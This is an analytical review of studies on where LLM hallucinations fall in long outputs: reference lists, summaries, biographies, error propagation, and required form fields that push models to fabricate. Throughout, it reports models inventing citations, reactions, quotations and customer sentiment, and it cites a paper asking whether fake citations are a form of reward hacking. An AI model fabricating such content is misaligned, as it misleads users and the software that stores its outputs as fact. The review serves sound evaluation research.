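### Requests for 10, 20 and 30 references

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, asked for longer lists and found no such pattern. They tested thirteen models, nearly all from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1. Each request was for 10, 20 or 30 references in one of 40 areas of computer science, with web search and step-by-step reasoning either both on or both off. The prompt required exactly that number of references and prohibited an empty list, so every slot was required.

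A reference counted as valid if its title closely matched that of a real work in bibliographic databases or on the web, even if the authors or year were wrong. The researchers checked 400 valid and 400 invalid references by hand and confirmed all of the valid ones and 392 of the invalid ones.

Xu and colleagues requested 375,440 references and could extract 331,809. About half were invalid. The invalid share ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 21.8% and GPT-5 at 50.9%. Asking for more references per request did not consistently raise or lower that share across models. They conclude that the errors reflect the limits of what a model knows about the literature, not how much it has to write.

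This need not contradict a step at the third reference. Suppose a model's first two references have accuracy *h* and all later ones have accuracy *p*. A list of *N* references then has average accuracy

$$A_N = p + \frac{2(h - p)}{N}$$

The two good references matter less and less as the list grows. The title scores of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct happen to fit this formula exactly, with *h* = 61.6% and *p* = 24.1%. (Both values are inferred from the averages, not measured by position.) Extending the formula to the sizes in *GhostCite* gives:

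| References requested | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average title accuracy | 39.1% | 31.6% | 29.1% | 27.9% | 26.6% |

A drop of 37.5 points at the third reference therefore produces a difference of only 5 points between requests for 10 and 30. The margins of error in *GhostCite* are about 1 to 3 points per model when all request sizes are combined, and they would be wider for each size alone. A difference of 5 points could easily go unnoticed in a single model, but this is less likely across thirteen models, since most should differ in the same direction. The larger models therefore probably have a smaller drop or none. A decline as steep as that of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct would have been hard to miss if it continued past the fifteenth reference.

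Failed outputs may also have made the comparison less reliable. Xu and colleagues excluded responses that their software could not read as JSON, which removed 9.4% of responses but 11.6% of references. Either the longer lists failed more often, or some models returned fewer references than the prompt required. In both cases, the remaining 30-reference lists may come from responses in which a model performed better than usual.

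Comparing requests of different sizes does not show whether accuracy depends on a reference's position in the list. Suppose a model opens every list with classic papers and ends with recent ones, whatever the length, and gets 80% right in the first half and 40% in the second. Requests for 10 and for 30 references would both average 60%, so comparing them would miss the 40-point difference between halves. Conversely, a model might answer a request for 30 by covering more obscure subtopics and scattering them through the list. Its average would then be lower than for a request for 10, with no trend from top to bottom. *GhostCite* therefore leaves open whether late references are worse than early ones in the models tested.

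### Why the first references might do better

Famous works are easier to cite correctly. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Niimi in which accuracy rose with the logarithm of a work's citation count. Rao and colleagues describe another study, of 274,000 references that GPT-4o wrote without search. Between 40% and 50% of the references existed, and about 90% of those were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field.

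These findings alone could explain the step if models begin with the works they know best. Chen and colleagues favour this kind of account, in which a model uses up its most reliable memories early. The less famous paper listed third would then do just as badly if it were listed first.

Another possible explanation is self-conditioning on earlier errors. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of conversations, looks for this by counting how often incorrect references from a model's first answer recur in its later answers. Something similar could happen within a list. But errors accumulate as a list grows, so under this explanation references should keep getting worse, at least for a while. A sudden rise followed by a level stretch fits that poorly, and the continuing fall in title accuracy would fit it better.

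### Lists of facts that have an answer for every slot

Lists of references are unusual because the model chooses from what could be thousands of eligible papers. A question such as which of an artist's songs were nominated for an award has a fixed set of answers. For *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) collected 9,045 such questions from Wikipedia tables, each with 3 to 10 correct items, and put them to 34 models without giving them the tables.

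The main score, F1, combines precision, which falls when the model lists extra items, and recall, which falls when it leaves items out. Software pairs each item in the model's list with the most similar item in the correct list, and a language model judges whether the two match. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 36.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 35.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which always reasons before it answers, scored 60.7%.

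List length made little difference. Models typically scored only 1 to 3 points higher when the correct list had exactly three items than when it had four or more, and scores were fairly stable for lists of four to eight. If a model had the step inferred above for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, its average accuracy would fall almost 16 points, from 49.1% on lists of three to 33.5% on lists of eight. F1 is not the same as average accuracy, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

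The flat result makes it unlikely that writing a fourth or an eighth item is much harder in itself, at least in short lists. It doesn't rule out a position effect, because Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran scored whole lists. Lists of different lengths also answer different questions, so the longer lists may cover easier subjects, which could hide a decline.

Lack of knowledge limited these models. When the researchers supplied the Wikipedia page containing the answer, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 34.6% to 84.7%, and Gemma 4 31B's rose from 16.0% to 80.5%. A model given the facts can evidently fill most of a list, including the later slots.

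About 15% of the questions require a list in a particular order, such as the first eight holders of an office. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.5% on these questions when order did not count and 43.1% when it did. Scoring those answers item by item would help show the effect of position, because the question fixes which fact belongs in each slot and the model cannot start with the facts it is most likely to get right.

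### Twenty-five slots and at most fifteen answers

An older experiment found a strong pattern by position, but its conditions made such a pattern almost inevitable. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) wrote 95 questions about common knowledge and gave each to a model as the start of a list. One prompt introduced "the following 25 colors" in the Olympic rings, which have only five, and ended with the number 1 for the model to continue.

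Ivgi and colleagues labelled each item as correct, invented or a repeat of an earlier one. Pythia-12B, a model from 2023, almost always gave correct answers first, then invented ones, then repeats. Other models of the time, from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and OLMo families, tended to do the same. To test the pattern, the researchers calculated how often neighbouring items followed that order and compared the result with lists in random order. For every pair of model and dataset, the difference was far too large to be chance (*p* < 10⁻⁸).

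No question had more than fifteen correct answers, so at least ten of the 25 slots had to be wrong. The Olympic rings question had only five, so at least twenty had to be wrong. A model that gives the answers it knows before guessing will produce good early items and bad late ones, even if position has no effect of its own. Repeats also contribute to this pattern by definition, because an item can only repeat an earlier one.

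Ivgi and colleagues then removed the number from the prompt, leaving only "the following colors", and the models still added false items. As the Pythia models got larger, the average number of repeats per list fell from 16.4 to 9.7, while inventions rose from 2.9 to 6.2. The request for 25 items was therefore not the only cause, though the first lines of a numbered list may have been enough to elicit false items from models that had learned only to continue text. When asked about a nonexistent person, so that no slot had a correct answer, the Pythia models never declined to answer.

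This result is dated because Pythia-12B was not trained to follow instructions and usually failed by repeating itself endlessly, which is not what users of current systems complain about. The experiment is still a clear example of late slots that are bad because the list has run out of answers.

### Models that give fewer references

A model can also avoid bad late items by stopping early. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten models on 101 topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. In most prompts that relied on memory, Naser instructed the models to cite only papers they were confident exist, but also to list at least eight.

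GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano gave the fewest references and had the lowest error rates:

| Models | References per model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% |
| The other eight | 6,802 to 8,952 | 28.9% to 56.8% |

Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained these two models to cite only when their confidence is high. The models did often fall short of the quota. They averaged fewer than three references per response, excluding responses to the control prompts, which told them not to cite anything.

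The low error rates are harder to interpret. In some of the prompts, models picked five papers from a list that Naser supplied, which required no recall. Prompts for "seminal" papers from memory had an error rate of 55.0%, and prompts for recent ones had 74.1%. The rate over all references was only 41.7%, so the total must include many easy choices from supplied lists. A model that often declined to name papers from memory but picked five from each list would get a low overall rate without being any more accurate at recall.

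The models' ranking also depends on the threshold for a match. Naser counted a reference as hallucinated if it scored below 80 out of 100 for similarity to a real record, but about 95% of a sample of references that scored between 65 and 79 were real. Counting references in that range as real lowers GPT-5-mini's rate to 9.3%, still the best of the ten, but moves GPT-5-nano from second place to fifth. Among the other eight models, giving fewer references was not associated with a lower error rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the second fewest and had the highest error rate, while DeepSeek V3.1 gave the second most and had the lowest.

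The number of references also affects any score based on whether an answer contains at least one invented source. If each reference independently has a 20% chance of being invented, an answer with three references has a 49% chance of containing at least one invention. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that when the prompt encouraged citations, models gave 1.94 per answer on legal questions, compared with 1.23 on academic ones, and that part of the jump in the legal fabrication rate came from this larger volume.

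The available results for models of late 2026 cover whole lists, not individual positions. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) tested ChatGPT Pro 5.5 on a literature review with a limit of 50 references. The model listed 44, all of them real papers with correct details. One error-free list of that length is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. Only four of the 44 were among the references a human expert had chosen.

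## Later sentences in long answers, and why they may be less accurate

An essay or summary has no numbered slots, so researchers who want to locate its errors have to divide it up first. Most begin by splitting the text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. For example, "The town opened a roundabout in 1998, next to the hospital" contains two, a date and a location. A checker then judges each fact separately, so each one has a verdict and a position in the text.

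### The last fifth of a summary

Yang and colleagues used this method on summaries of documents between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens long. They asked four models, all from 2024, for short summaries of 100 to 200 words and for long ones, with a target of up to 2,000 words for the longest documents.

A natural language inference model compared each atomic fact with every part of the source document, and the fact's best match became its entailment score. Yang and colleagues then cut each summary into five equal parts, averaged the scores in each part, and subtracted the last average from the mean of the other four:

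$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{b_1 + b_2 + b_3 + b_4}{4} - b_5$$

In one set of long summaries by Llama 3.1 8B, successive fifths scored 74, 75, 75, 73 and 64 out of 100. Scores stayed nearly level until the last fifth, which was about 10 points below the 74.25 average of the first four, so the sensitivity is about 10 points.

Averaging their results for Wikipedia articles over all eight document lengths gives these sensitivities, in points:

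| Model | Short summaries | Long summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4.8 | 0.7 |

(The paper's main text credits Llama with the long-summary figures that its appendix gives to GPT-4o mini. The table follows the appendix, and the mix-up matters little because both sets average about 8.)

Mistral is the exception, but only in its long summaries. These had sensitivities between −2.3 and 5.5, and often scored lowest at the beginning. Its short summaries got worse at the end for seven of the eight document lengths.

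The decline seems to depend more on how near a sentence is to the end than on how much text came before it. For documents of 7,000 tokens, GPT-4o mini's short summaries averaged only 172 words, yet their scores fell from 87 in the first fifth to 68 in the last. Its long summaries averaged 925 words, and their scores fell from 73 to 62. If the model lost accuracy after a certain number of words, the scores of its short summaries should not drop 19 points within 172 words.

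Closing sentences may be a different kind of sentence from earlier ones. Many summaries end with a remark such as "Overall, the town remains an important regional centre", which no single passage of the document states. Such a remark would get a lower entailment score even if it is a fair conclusion.

Yang and colleagues checked whether summaries naturally score lower at the end by comparing Llama's summaries of news articles with ones written by people. Llama's scores fell below 60 in the final part, while the scores for the human summaries dipped in the middle and then recovered. But the human summaries came from CNN/DailyMail, whose summaries are bullet-point highlights that rarely end with a general remark. Someone would have to read the low-scoring final facts to find out how many are false and how many are only vague.

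### Biographies of 100 to 500 words

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked an August 2024 version of GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, without giving it a source document, and varied only the requested length. Their checker compared each atomic fact with a Wikipedia page, then ran a Google search on any fact the page did not support. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89.3% of 786 sampled facts.

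Accuracy was 94.5% in biographies of 100 words, 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500. The formula for marginal accuracy in lists also works here, if facts are evenly spread through the text and a long biography starts out as accurate as a short one:

$$M = \frac{500 \times 90.5\% - 100 \times 94.5\%}{400} = 89.5\%$$

From the figure for 200 words, we can calculate that the second hundred words are 89.9% accurate and the next three hundred 89.4%. Accuracy therefore drops after the first hundred words and then stays almost level, much as it does after the second reference in lists. Zhao and colleagues also scored some sentences separately in another set of biographies. The first sentence was 97.1% accurate, the second 92.0%, and everything after the first 90.8%.

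The decline was smaller for 140 subjects other than people, such as the Hendra virus. Accuracy fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500, which implies that the added text was 96.6% accurate.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found a similar decline in newer models. The study tested eleven models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama 3 families, with extended reasoning turned off, on one set of prompts for biographies and another for varied topics. Claims later in an answer were significantly less likely to have support in 20 of the 22 combinations of model and prompt set. A version of Claude with web search labeled the claims.

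Chakrabarti expresses the decline as a percentage of the error rate at the start of the answer. By that measure it grows from 14% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 153% in the largest on the varied topics, and Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable. Converting the percentages back into error rates gives a different impression:

| Qwen3 model | Error rate at start | Error rate at end | Rise in points |
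|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 71.8% | 8.8 |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 56.9% | 18.6 |
| 4B | 26.5% | 49.4% | 22.9 |
| 8B | 21.2% | 41.7% | 20.5 |
| 14B | 18.7% | 34.1% | 15.4 |
| 32B | 11.1% | 28.1% | 17.0 |

The largest model makes fewer errors at the end of its answers than the 1.7B model makes at the start. Its error rate rises by a large percentage mainly because it starts low. Even so, its last claims are much less trustworthy than its first.

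### Does one false statement lead to another?

One possible cause is that the model conditions on its own earlier mistakes, which Zhao and colleagues call error propagation. They tested this by altering the first sentence of each biography and having GPT-4o write the rest. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943.

| First sentence | Accuracy of first sentence | Accuracy of second sentence | Accuracy of all text after the first |
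|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Altered | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The false opening did almost no harm, but the test was mild. Most of the first sentence stayed true, and little in an actor's career depends on being born a year later. Changing the person's profession would have been a harsher test.

*From Architecture to Output* (2026) describes 600 answers by three models to short factual questions. In 128 of those answers, the model stated a wrong fact and then made at least one claim that built on it. The paper's experiment replaces the first error with the correct answer in one version and with a different wrong answer in another. The second version is a useful control because editing a model's text might change what follows even if the edit doesn't make the text more accurate.

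Zhao and colleagues also tested whether errors cluster by measuring the correlation between errors in neighbouring facts. It was about 0.1 for GPT-4o and 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B, and close to zero for facts further apart. They call the effect weak. Chakrabarti, by contrast, describes errors as snowballing, because an unsupported claim made the next one 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported, with higher ratios in larger models.

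The two results are closer than they sound. If the error rate is *p* and the correlation between neighbours is *r*, then

$$P(\text{error after an error}) = p + r(1-p)$$

$$P(\text{error after a correct fact}) = p(1-r)$$

With an error rate of 9% and a correlation of 0.1, roughly GPT-4o's figures, the chance that a fact is false is 18.1% after a false fact and 8.1% after a true one. This "weak" correlation therefore means that a fact is more than twice as likely to be false after a false one. For Qwen3-4B, Chakrabarti's rates of unsupported claims are 60% after an unsupported claim and 39% after a supported one, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21, not far from the figure for Llama.

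This kind of clustering can't explain a long decline by itself. If each fact depends only on the one before, a correlation of 0.1 shrinks to 0.01 after two facts and 0.001 after three. The clustering also may not come from one error causing the next. A model with no information about someone's education will probably get both the university and the graduation year wrong, and those facts tend to appear next to each other.

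Chakrabarti therefore tested an intervention in which a larger model from the same family ran alongside the one writing the answer. Where the two models diverged strongly, software reduced the probability of words on which their disagreement was far from average, while keeping the average disagreement constant. With the best setting for each of six models, unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. Chakrabarti takes this as evidence that lingering risk from one error causes the next. But the larger model helped determine which words became less likely, so the improvement may have come from its knowledge.

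The clearest evidence for error propagation comes from tasks that require no factual recall. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* covers more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks with exactly one correct output. In one, the model writes the matching letter for each letter in a DNA sequence. Models were more accurate early in their outputs than late. The researchers then corrupted or corrected letters the model had already written and had it write the next one again. Corrupting letters lowered accuracy more than correcting them raised it, and correctness across the whole preceding output mattered about twice as much as correctness in the last ten letters.

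Copying out a DNA sequence doesn't require recalling facts, so missing knowledge can't explain why accuracy declines on that task. It is less clear whether the same thing happens with facts. A wrong letter breaks a simple rule that can be checked from the model's output alone, but a wrong birth date looks like any other date.

### The same topic after a longer text

Another possible cause is that models write less accurately when they have already written more text. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies in two sections. The first covered the person's early life or personal life and varied in length. The second always covered the person's career in about 200 words, and the researchers scored only that section.

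Career accuracy hardly changed when other sections grew longer. It went from 92.50% to 92.26% when the early-life section grew from 100 to about 400 words, and from 92.49% to 92.79% when the personal-life section grew from about 150 to 450 words.

This is close to a direct test of a position effect, because the topic and length of the scored section stayed the same and only its place changed. GPT-4o showed no meaningful effect over those distances. The DNA experiment did find that accuracy fell with length, a separate effect, but 95% of the eventual drop occurred within the first 67 letters. Zhao and colleagues started their comparison at 100 words, so they could have missed a drop that had already levelled off by then.

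Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, found a much steeper fall in accuracy. They put five factual questions about one topic into a single prompt, so the answer resembles a form with five required slots. Across 16 small models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, accuracy dropped from 51.3% on the first question to 30.1% on the fifth.

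The later questions may have been harder, however. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles, and it could easily have started with the central facts and ended with details. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also put every question to the models on its own, so their data could settle this. Asked alone, the fifth questions should score about 51% if position caused the whole decline, and about 30% if difficulty did. But the published comparison combines all five slots. Nearly every model did better on separate questions, so asking them together probably lowers scores somewhat, but that doesn't show how much of the drop falls on the later ones.

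The study also reports momentum in errors, with accuracy at 24% after three wrong answers in a row, compared with a baseline of 45%. However, half of the topics came from rarely viewed Wikipedia pages, and three wrong answers in a row make it more likely that the topic is one of those. The next answer could then be wrong because the topic is obscure, regardless of what the model wrote before it.

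### Running out of reliable facts

Zhao and colleagues favour an explanation they call facts exhaustion, in which a model uses up its most reliable knowledge first. Chen and colleagues gave the same kind of explanation for lists of references.

One experiment had GPT-4o write a total of 800 words about a person, half on early life and half on career, and varied the number of topics per answer. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote a separate 400-word answer on each topic. In the other, it wrote two 400-word answers that each gave 200 words to both topics, with the order reversed in the second answer.

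| Topics | One topic per answer | Two topics per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Early life and career | 86.02% | 88.27% |
| Early life and personal life | 82.49% | 85.35% |

The gaps look small because the first 200 words on each topic dilute them. If those words are as accurate as a 200-word section, the second 200 words on early life and career are 2 × 86.02 − 88.27 = 83.8% accurate. For early life and personal life, the figure is 79.6%. Continuing with the same topic therefore lowers accuracy by about 4.5 to 6 points compared with starting a new one at the same total length.

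This is the best-supported explanation for GPT-4o's biographies, but it is an inference from the pattern of errors, since nobody observed which facts the model had left. One of the paper's examples doesn't fit it well. A 200-word biography of an Indian judge said that he became a chief justice in 2009, which Zhao and colleagues count as false, but the 100-word version said he took the post in February 2010. The model evidently had a better date available and did not use it in the longer text.

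Topics also differ in difficulty. Career sections were about 92.5% accurate in the earlier experiment. If the career and early-life sections contain similar numbers of facts, their combined score of 88.27% implies about 84% for early life. That difference of 8 points is twice the drop in accuracy between biographies of 100 and 500 words. An answer that covers a difficult topic last will therefore appear to become less accurate as it goes on.

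Chakrabarti disputes that missing knowledge explains the decline, partly because the decline also appears for subjects with a Wikipedia page. It was significant in 10 of 11 models for those subjects, compared with 6 of 11 for subjects without a page. But running out of facts would produce a decline for well-known subjects too, since a model can have learned the main facts about someone famous but not enough to fill 500 words. For an obscure subject, the first sentence may already be a guess, which leaves less room for accuracy to fall.

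If the model runs out of reliable facts, it is also hard to tell whether late errors come from their position or from the required length. A 500-word answer requires more facts than a 100-word answer, and the extra facts come last. In these experiments, GPT-4o could not stop when it had nothing reliable left to add. If it had stopped at 150 words for some people, the late errors might have disappeared even though position still affected its writing in the same way.

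### Attention in long summaries

Yang and colleagues propose that later sentences in their summaries are less accurate because the model increasingly draws on its own summary and less on the document. Running out of memorised facts is a poor explanation here, because the document supplies the facts and a summary of up to 30% of its length should leave plenty of material unused.

Their evidence concerns attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when computing the next. They divided the document and summary into blocks of 100 tokens and compared the attention associated with the summary's first, middle and last sentences. In Llama, the last sentence had nearly four times as much as the other two. In Mistral, whose long summaries mostly did not decline, all three had similar amounts.

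That is a correlation across two models, which also differ in their training data and in many other ways. Yang and colleagues did not change the attention weights to test whether accuracy changed. The causation could even be reversed, since ending an answer with a general conclusion may lead a model to attend more to the text it has just generated.

Researchers have proposed a similar account for models that describe images. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports that three older models invented more objects later in their descriptions. Its experiments, which altered the image or the preceding text, suggest that context, and not just length, may be an underlying cause.

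### What reduced the decline in summaries

Yang and colleagues tried four methods on 7,000-token documents. BooookScore splits the document into chunks, summarises each one and merges the results. MInference processes long inputs faster by computing only part of the attention. LongWriter is Llama 3.1 8B with extra training on long outputs. AdaCAD adjusts the word probabilities to give the supplied document more influence.

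| Method | Mean of first four fifths | Last fifth | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 74.3 | 64 | 10.3 |
| BooookScore | 77.0 | 75 | 2.0 |
| MInference | 76.0 | 69 | 7.0 |
| LongWriter | 76.5 | 70 | 6.5 |
| AdaCAD | 79.8 | 64 | 15.8 |

AdaCAD has the worst sensitivity because it improved the earlier parts of answers, while the last fifth scored 64 with or without it. A user would still be better off with AdaCAD, which is a good reason to report the scores as well as the difference between them.

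The AdaCAD result also counts somewhat against the attention account. If late sentences are worse because the document has too little influence on them, a method that increases its influence should help those sentences most. AdaCAD instead raised scores by 5.5 points in the first four fifths of the answers and left them unchanged in the last fifth.

LongWriter's summaries averaged 3,291 words, compared with 834 for ordinary Llama. If the scored summaries were typical, LongWriter's last fifth began around word 2,600 and still scored higher than Llama's, which began around word 670. So the number of words already written can't be what matters most, at least once a model has been trained for long outputs. The difference between LongWriter and MInference is too small to mean much, because another set of Llama summaries in the same paper, for the same type and length of document, differs from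 the baseline by up to 4 points in individual fifths.

Summarising in chunks worked best, but it changes several things at once. The model reads a shorter document each time, writes shorter texts, and produces the final version from summaries instead of the original. Any of these could have helped. If ordinary summaries follow the order of the document, chunking may also keep the model from neglecting the document's final pages, which would be a problem with how the model reads the input.

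Researchers could test whether recall and summarising decline for the same reason by repeating the biography task with each person's Wikipedia page in the prompt and comparing where the errors fall. If recall declines because the model runs out of facts, supplying them should remove most of the decline, provided that the page has enough material for 500 words. If later sentences are still worse, the problem lies in how the model reads or writes. The experiment would need current models, because Chakrabarti left out summarising and the main results on summaries still come from four models released in 2024.

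## Required fields when the evidence is missing

The biography experiments couldn't separate the effect of a late position in the output from that of a required length. Usman designed *PhantomFill* to test only the effect of requiring a field to be filled. The inputs contain no answer, and the only thing that changes is whether the output format lets the model indicate that the answer is missing.

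### One question in three formats

The main test uses 40 made-up social media posts on topics such as health claims, parenting and urban policy. Each post comes with like and reply counts (12,400 and 870, for example) but not the text of any reply. The model has to describe how people are reacting. Because it has no replies to draw on, any specific statement about their views is invented.

In the prose version, the model writes two to four sentences and may say that it has no replies to read. In the form with escape values, it fills in JSON fields but may enter "insufficient_evidence" in a fixed-choice field and null in a text or list field. In the required form, it must choose a sentiment from a fixed list, list a minimum number of themes and give a representative quotation, and no field accepts an escape value.

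Usman defines two scores. The coerced fabrication rate (CFR) comes from the required form:

$$\text{CFR} = \frac{\text{outputs with an invented value}}{\text{all outputs}}$$

An output counts as fabricated if it contains at least one invented field. The CFR is the fraction of outputs that are fabricated on the required form, and the escape utilization rate (EUR) is 1 minus that fraction on the form with escape values. A refusal counts as not fabricated, so a model that refuses every required form has a CFR of 0%. Similarly, if a model answers in prose instead of filling in the form with escape values, its answer counts toward the EUR even though it never entered an escape value.

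The table gives the percentage of outputs with an invention in each format.

| Model | Prose | Form with escape values | Required form |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Six other open models | 92–100 | 98–100 | 100 |

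GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 prose answers, in none of 40 forms with escape values, and in all 40 required forms. In one case it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies that didn't exist. The increase from 0% to 100% between the two forms is an obligation effect.

### Refusing the form

Haiku scored 0% in the required form because all 40 times it explained in prose why it couldn't fill the fields, rather than filling in the form honestly. Opus refused 39 of 53 required forms, invented something in seven, and did neither in the other seven. Usman calls the downside of such honesty a "refusal tax", because software that expects JSON will treat a prose explanation as a crash.

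These refusals were possible because Usman ran the Claude models through Anthropic's command-line tool, where they could answer in prose instead of filling in the requested form. A service that enforces the schema would remove that option. The experiment doesn't show what Haiku would enter in that case, so its 0% may not hold for developers who use enforced output.

A model can also produce invalid output because the form is too large, rather than because it is declining to fill a field without evidence. In *ExtractBench*, none of the frontier models tested could produce valid output for a financial form with 369 fields. Evaluators therefore need to read invalid outputs before counting them as refusals.

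### Escape values under enforcement

Usman ran five of the open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, under constrained decoding to test whether they had invented answers only because they misunderstood a form described in a prompt. In one condition the grammar allowed the escape values, so the models could always have written them. All five still invented something in every output.

The models never used an escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quotation, but they used one 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy. (The paper reports 203 outputs in its text and 200 in its table.) Usman concludes that the models detect the option but don't use it where it would replace an answer.

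The order of the fields is another possible explanation. In the typical output that Usman describes, the level of controversy comes last, after a sentiment, three themes and a quotation. The models may use the escape value there because of the field's subject or its position. Moving the controversy field to the front would distinguish these explanations.

Enforcing a grammar can also make a model decline less often, even when the grammar allows declining. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) gave small Qwen3 models a request and ten tools (programs they can call), and asked them to name the right tool or answer "None". A grammar that allowed only the ten names and "None" lowered the share of correct "None" answers by up to 29.5 points in four of six model-language combinations, compared with free answers of up to 256 tokens, and did not raise it in the other two.

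Some of the loss came from leaving no room to explain. But in English, the smallest model's score fell from 59.0% to 35.5% when Lee added the grammar to answers already limited to one line. In Korean, the same change raised its score from 44.0% to 63.5%. Across the study, most of the answers that the grammar repaired had been unreadable before.

The fall in English is compatible with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues that enforcement cannot lower the chance of a correct answer that fits the format, because the proof concerns one exact answer and a model can decline in several wordings. Suppose a model gives 60% probability to "The answer is None", 15% to a bare "None" and 25% to a tool's name, so it declines 75% of the time. The grammar forbids the longer wording, which leaves "None" with 15/40, or 37.5%, and the tool with 62.5%. The bare "None" has become more likely, as the proof requires,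 but the model now declines half as often.

### An instruction that failed in the required form

Usman also added an instruction that forbade inferring sentiment and told the model to say when it had no reactions to read. When models answered in prose, the instruction cut inventions from 39% to 4%. When they had to fill in the form, it made no difference for GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma 4 models, four of the six tested. Phi-4's rate fell from 100% to 0% because it returned a form full of nulls, and Opus avoided inventions with or without the instruction.

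The two results aren't closely comparable, because the 39% comes from an earlier wording of the task, not from the prose answers in the table above. The required-form test also had only ten outputs per model, and ten inventions out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%. Still, if the instruction had worked as well on GPT-5.5's required forms as it did in prose, it would almost certainly have prevented some of the ten inventions.

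GPT-5.5 couldn't have met both demands, because none of the allowed sentiment values meant "no data". OpenAI's guide advises developers to tell the model to return empty values or a fixed sentence when the input doesn't fit the schema, but a field restricted to a list of values can't hold either unless the list includes it.

Instructions not to fabricate can work very well when the output has somewhere for the model to say it doesn't know. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *PEN-STACK*, asked three models for 240 quantities used in designing changes to a genome, such as the expected number of off-target sites. Only specialised software can calculate these quantities, and the models did not have it. With a plain prompt, the models invented between 97.1% and 100% of them. After coaching against fabrication, two models invented none and the third, with only 1.5 billion parameters, invented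 five. Ali and colleagues counted a quantity as invented only if the model stated it as fact, so a model could comply by saying that it didn't know. But the models and tasks differ from Usman's, so the difference in results may not be due to the format.

### Menus and free text

A second test used 20 support tickets. Each gave details such as the length of the customer's call, its priority and the number of earlier contacts, but the message itself read "call audio not transcribed". GPT-5.5 invented nothing in prose or in the form with escape values, and something in every required form. The inventions were very unevenly spread over the required fields:

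| Required field | Type | Invented by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | Menu | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | List with a minimum length | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quotation | Free text | 0 of 20 |

In the quotation field, GPT-5.5 wrote disclaimers such as "no quote available". The menu had no room for one. Its fabrication rate of 100% by output is therefore only 23 of 60 fields, or 38%. (The paper's abstract says that GPT-5.5 quotes customers it never heard, which these counts contradict.)

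The sentiment entries are also mild inventions. GPT-5.5 called a customer "frustrated" when the ticket was high priority and followed three earlier contacts. A support worker might guess the same, but the menu has no way to mark the entry as a guess, and the software that reads it will store it as a fact about the customer.

A free-text field lets a model say that evidence is missing, but doesn't guarantee that it will. In the enforced run on the social media posts, the quotation field accepted null, but the five open models never entered null. So a council that uses GPT-5.5 and adds a menu for strength of evidence to its table of road safety policies should probably worry about that menu before the source column, while with one of the open models it would have to worry about both.

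None of the three Claude models invented anything about the tickets in any format. Sonnet refused all 20 required forms, although it had invented reactions in 90% of the forms about posts. Usman suggests that training may discourage attributing invented words to one person more than it discourages summarising a crowd. Requiring a word-for-word quotation also makes the missing evidence hard to overlook.

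The refusals depended on the evidence. In a control where the ticket included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled every required field correctly in all 20 cases.

### How much of the invention comes from the form?

Usman writes that "the form itself causes hallucination". This fairly describes GPT-5.5, but most of the other models invented reactions with or without a form. The nine open models invented reactions 91% of the time on average in prose, so the required form added only 9 points. Sonnet did slightly worse in prose than in either form, and Haiku stopped inventing reactions altogether when the fields became required.

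Prose and the required form also differ in ways other than whether the model has to fill a field. A prose answer can make one careful statement, while the form demands several, and any one of them can make the output fail. A program checks the forms, but a language model judges the prose. This judge agreed with a second one on 93% of answers, with a chance-corrected agreement coefficient of 0.61.

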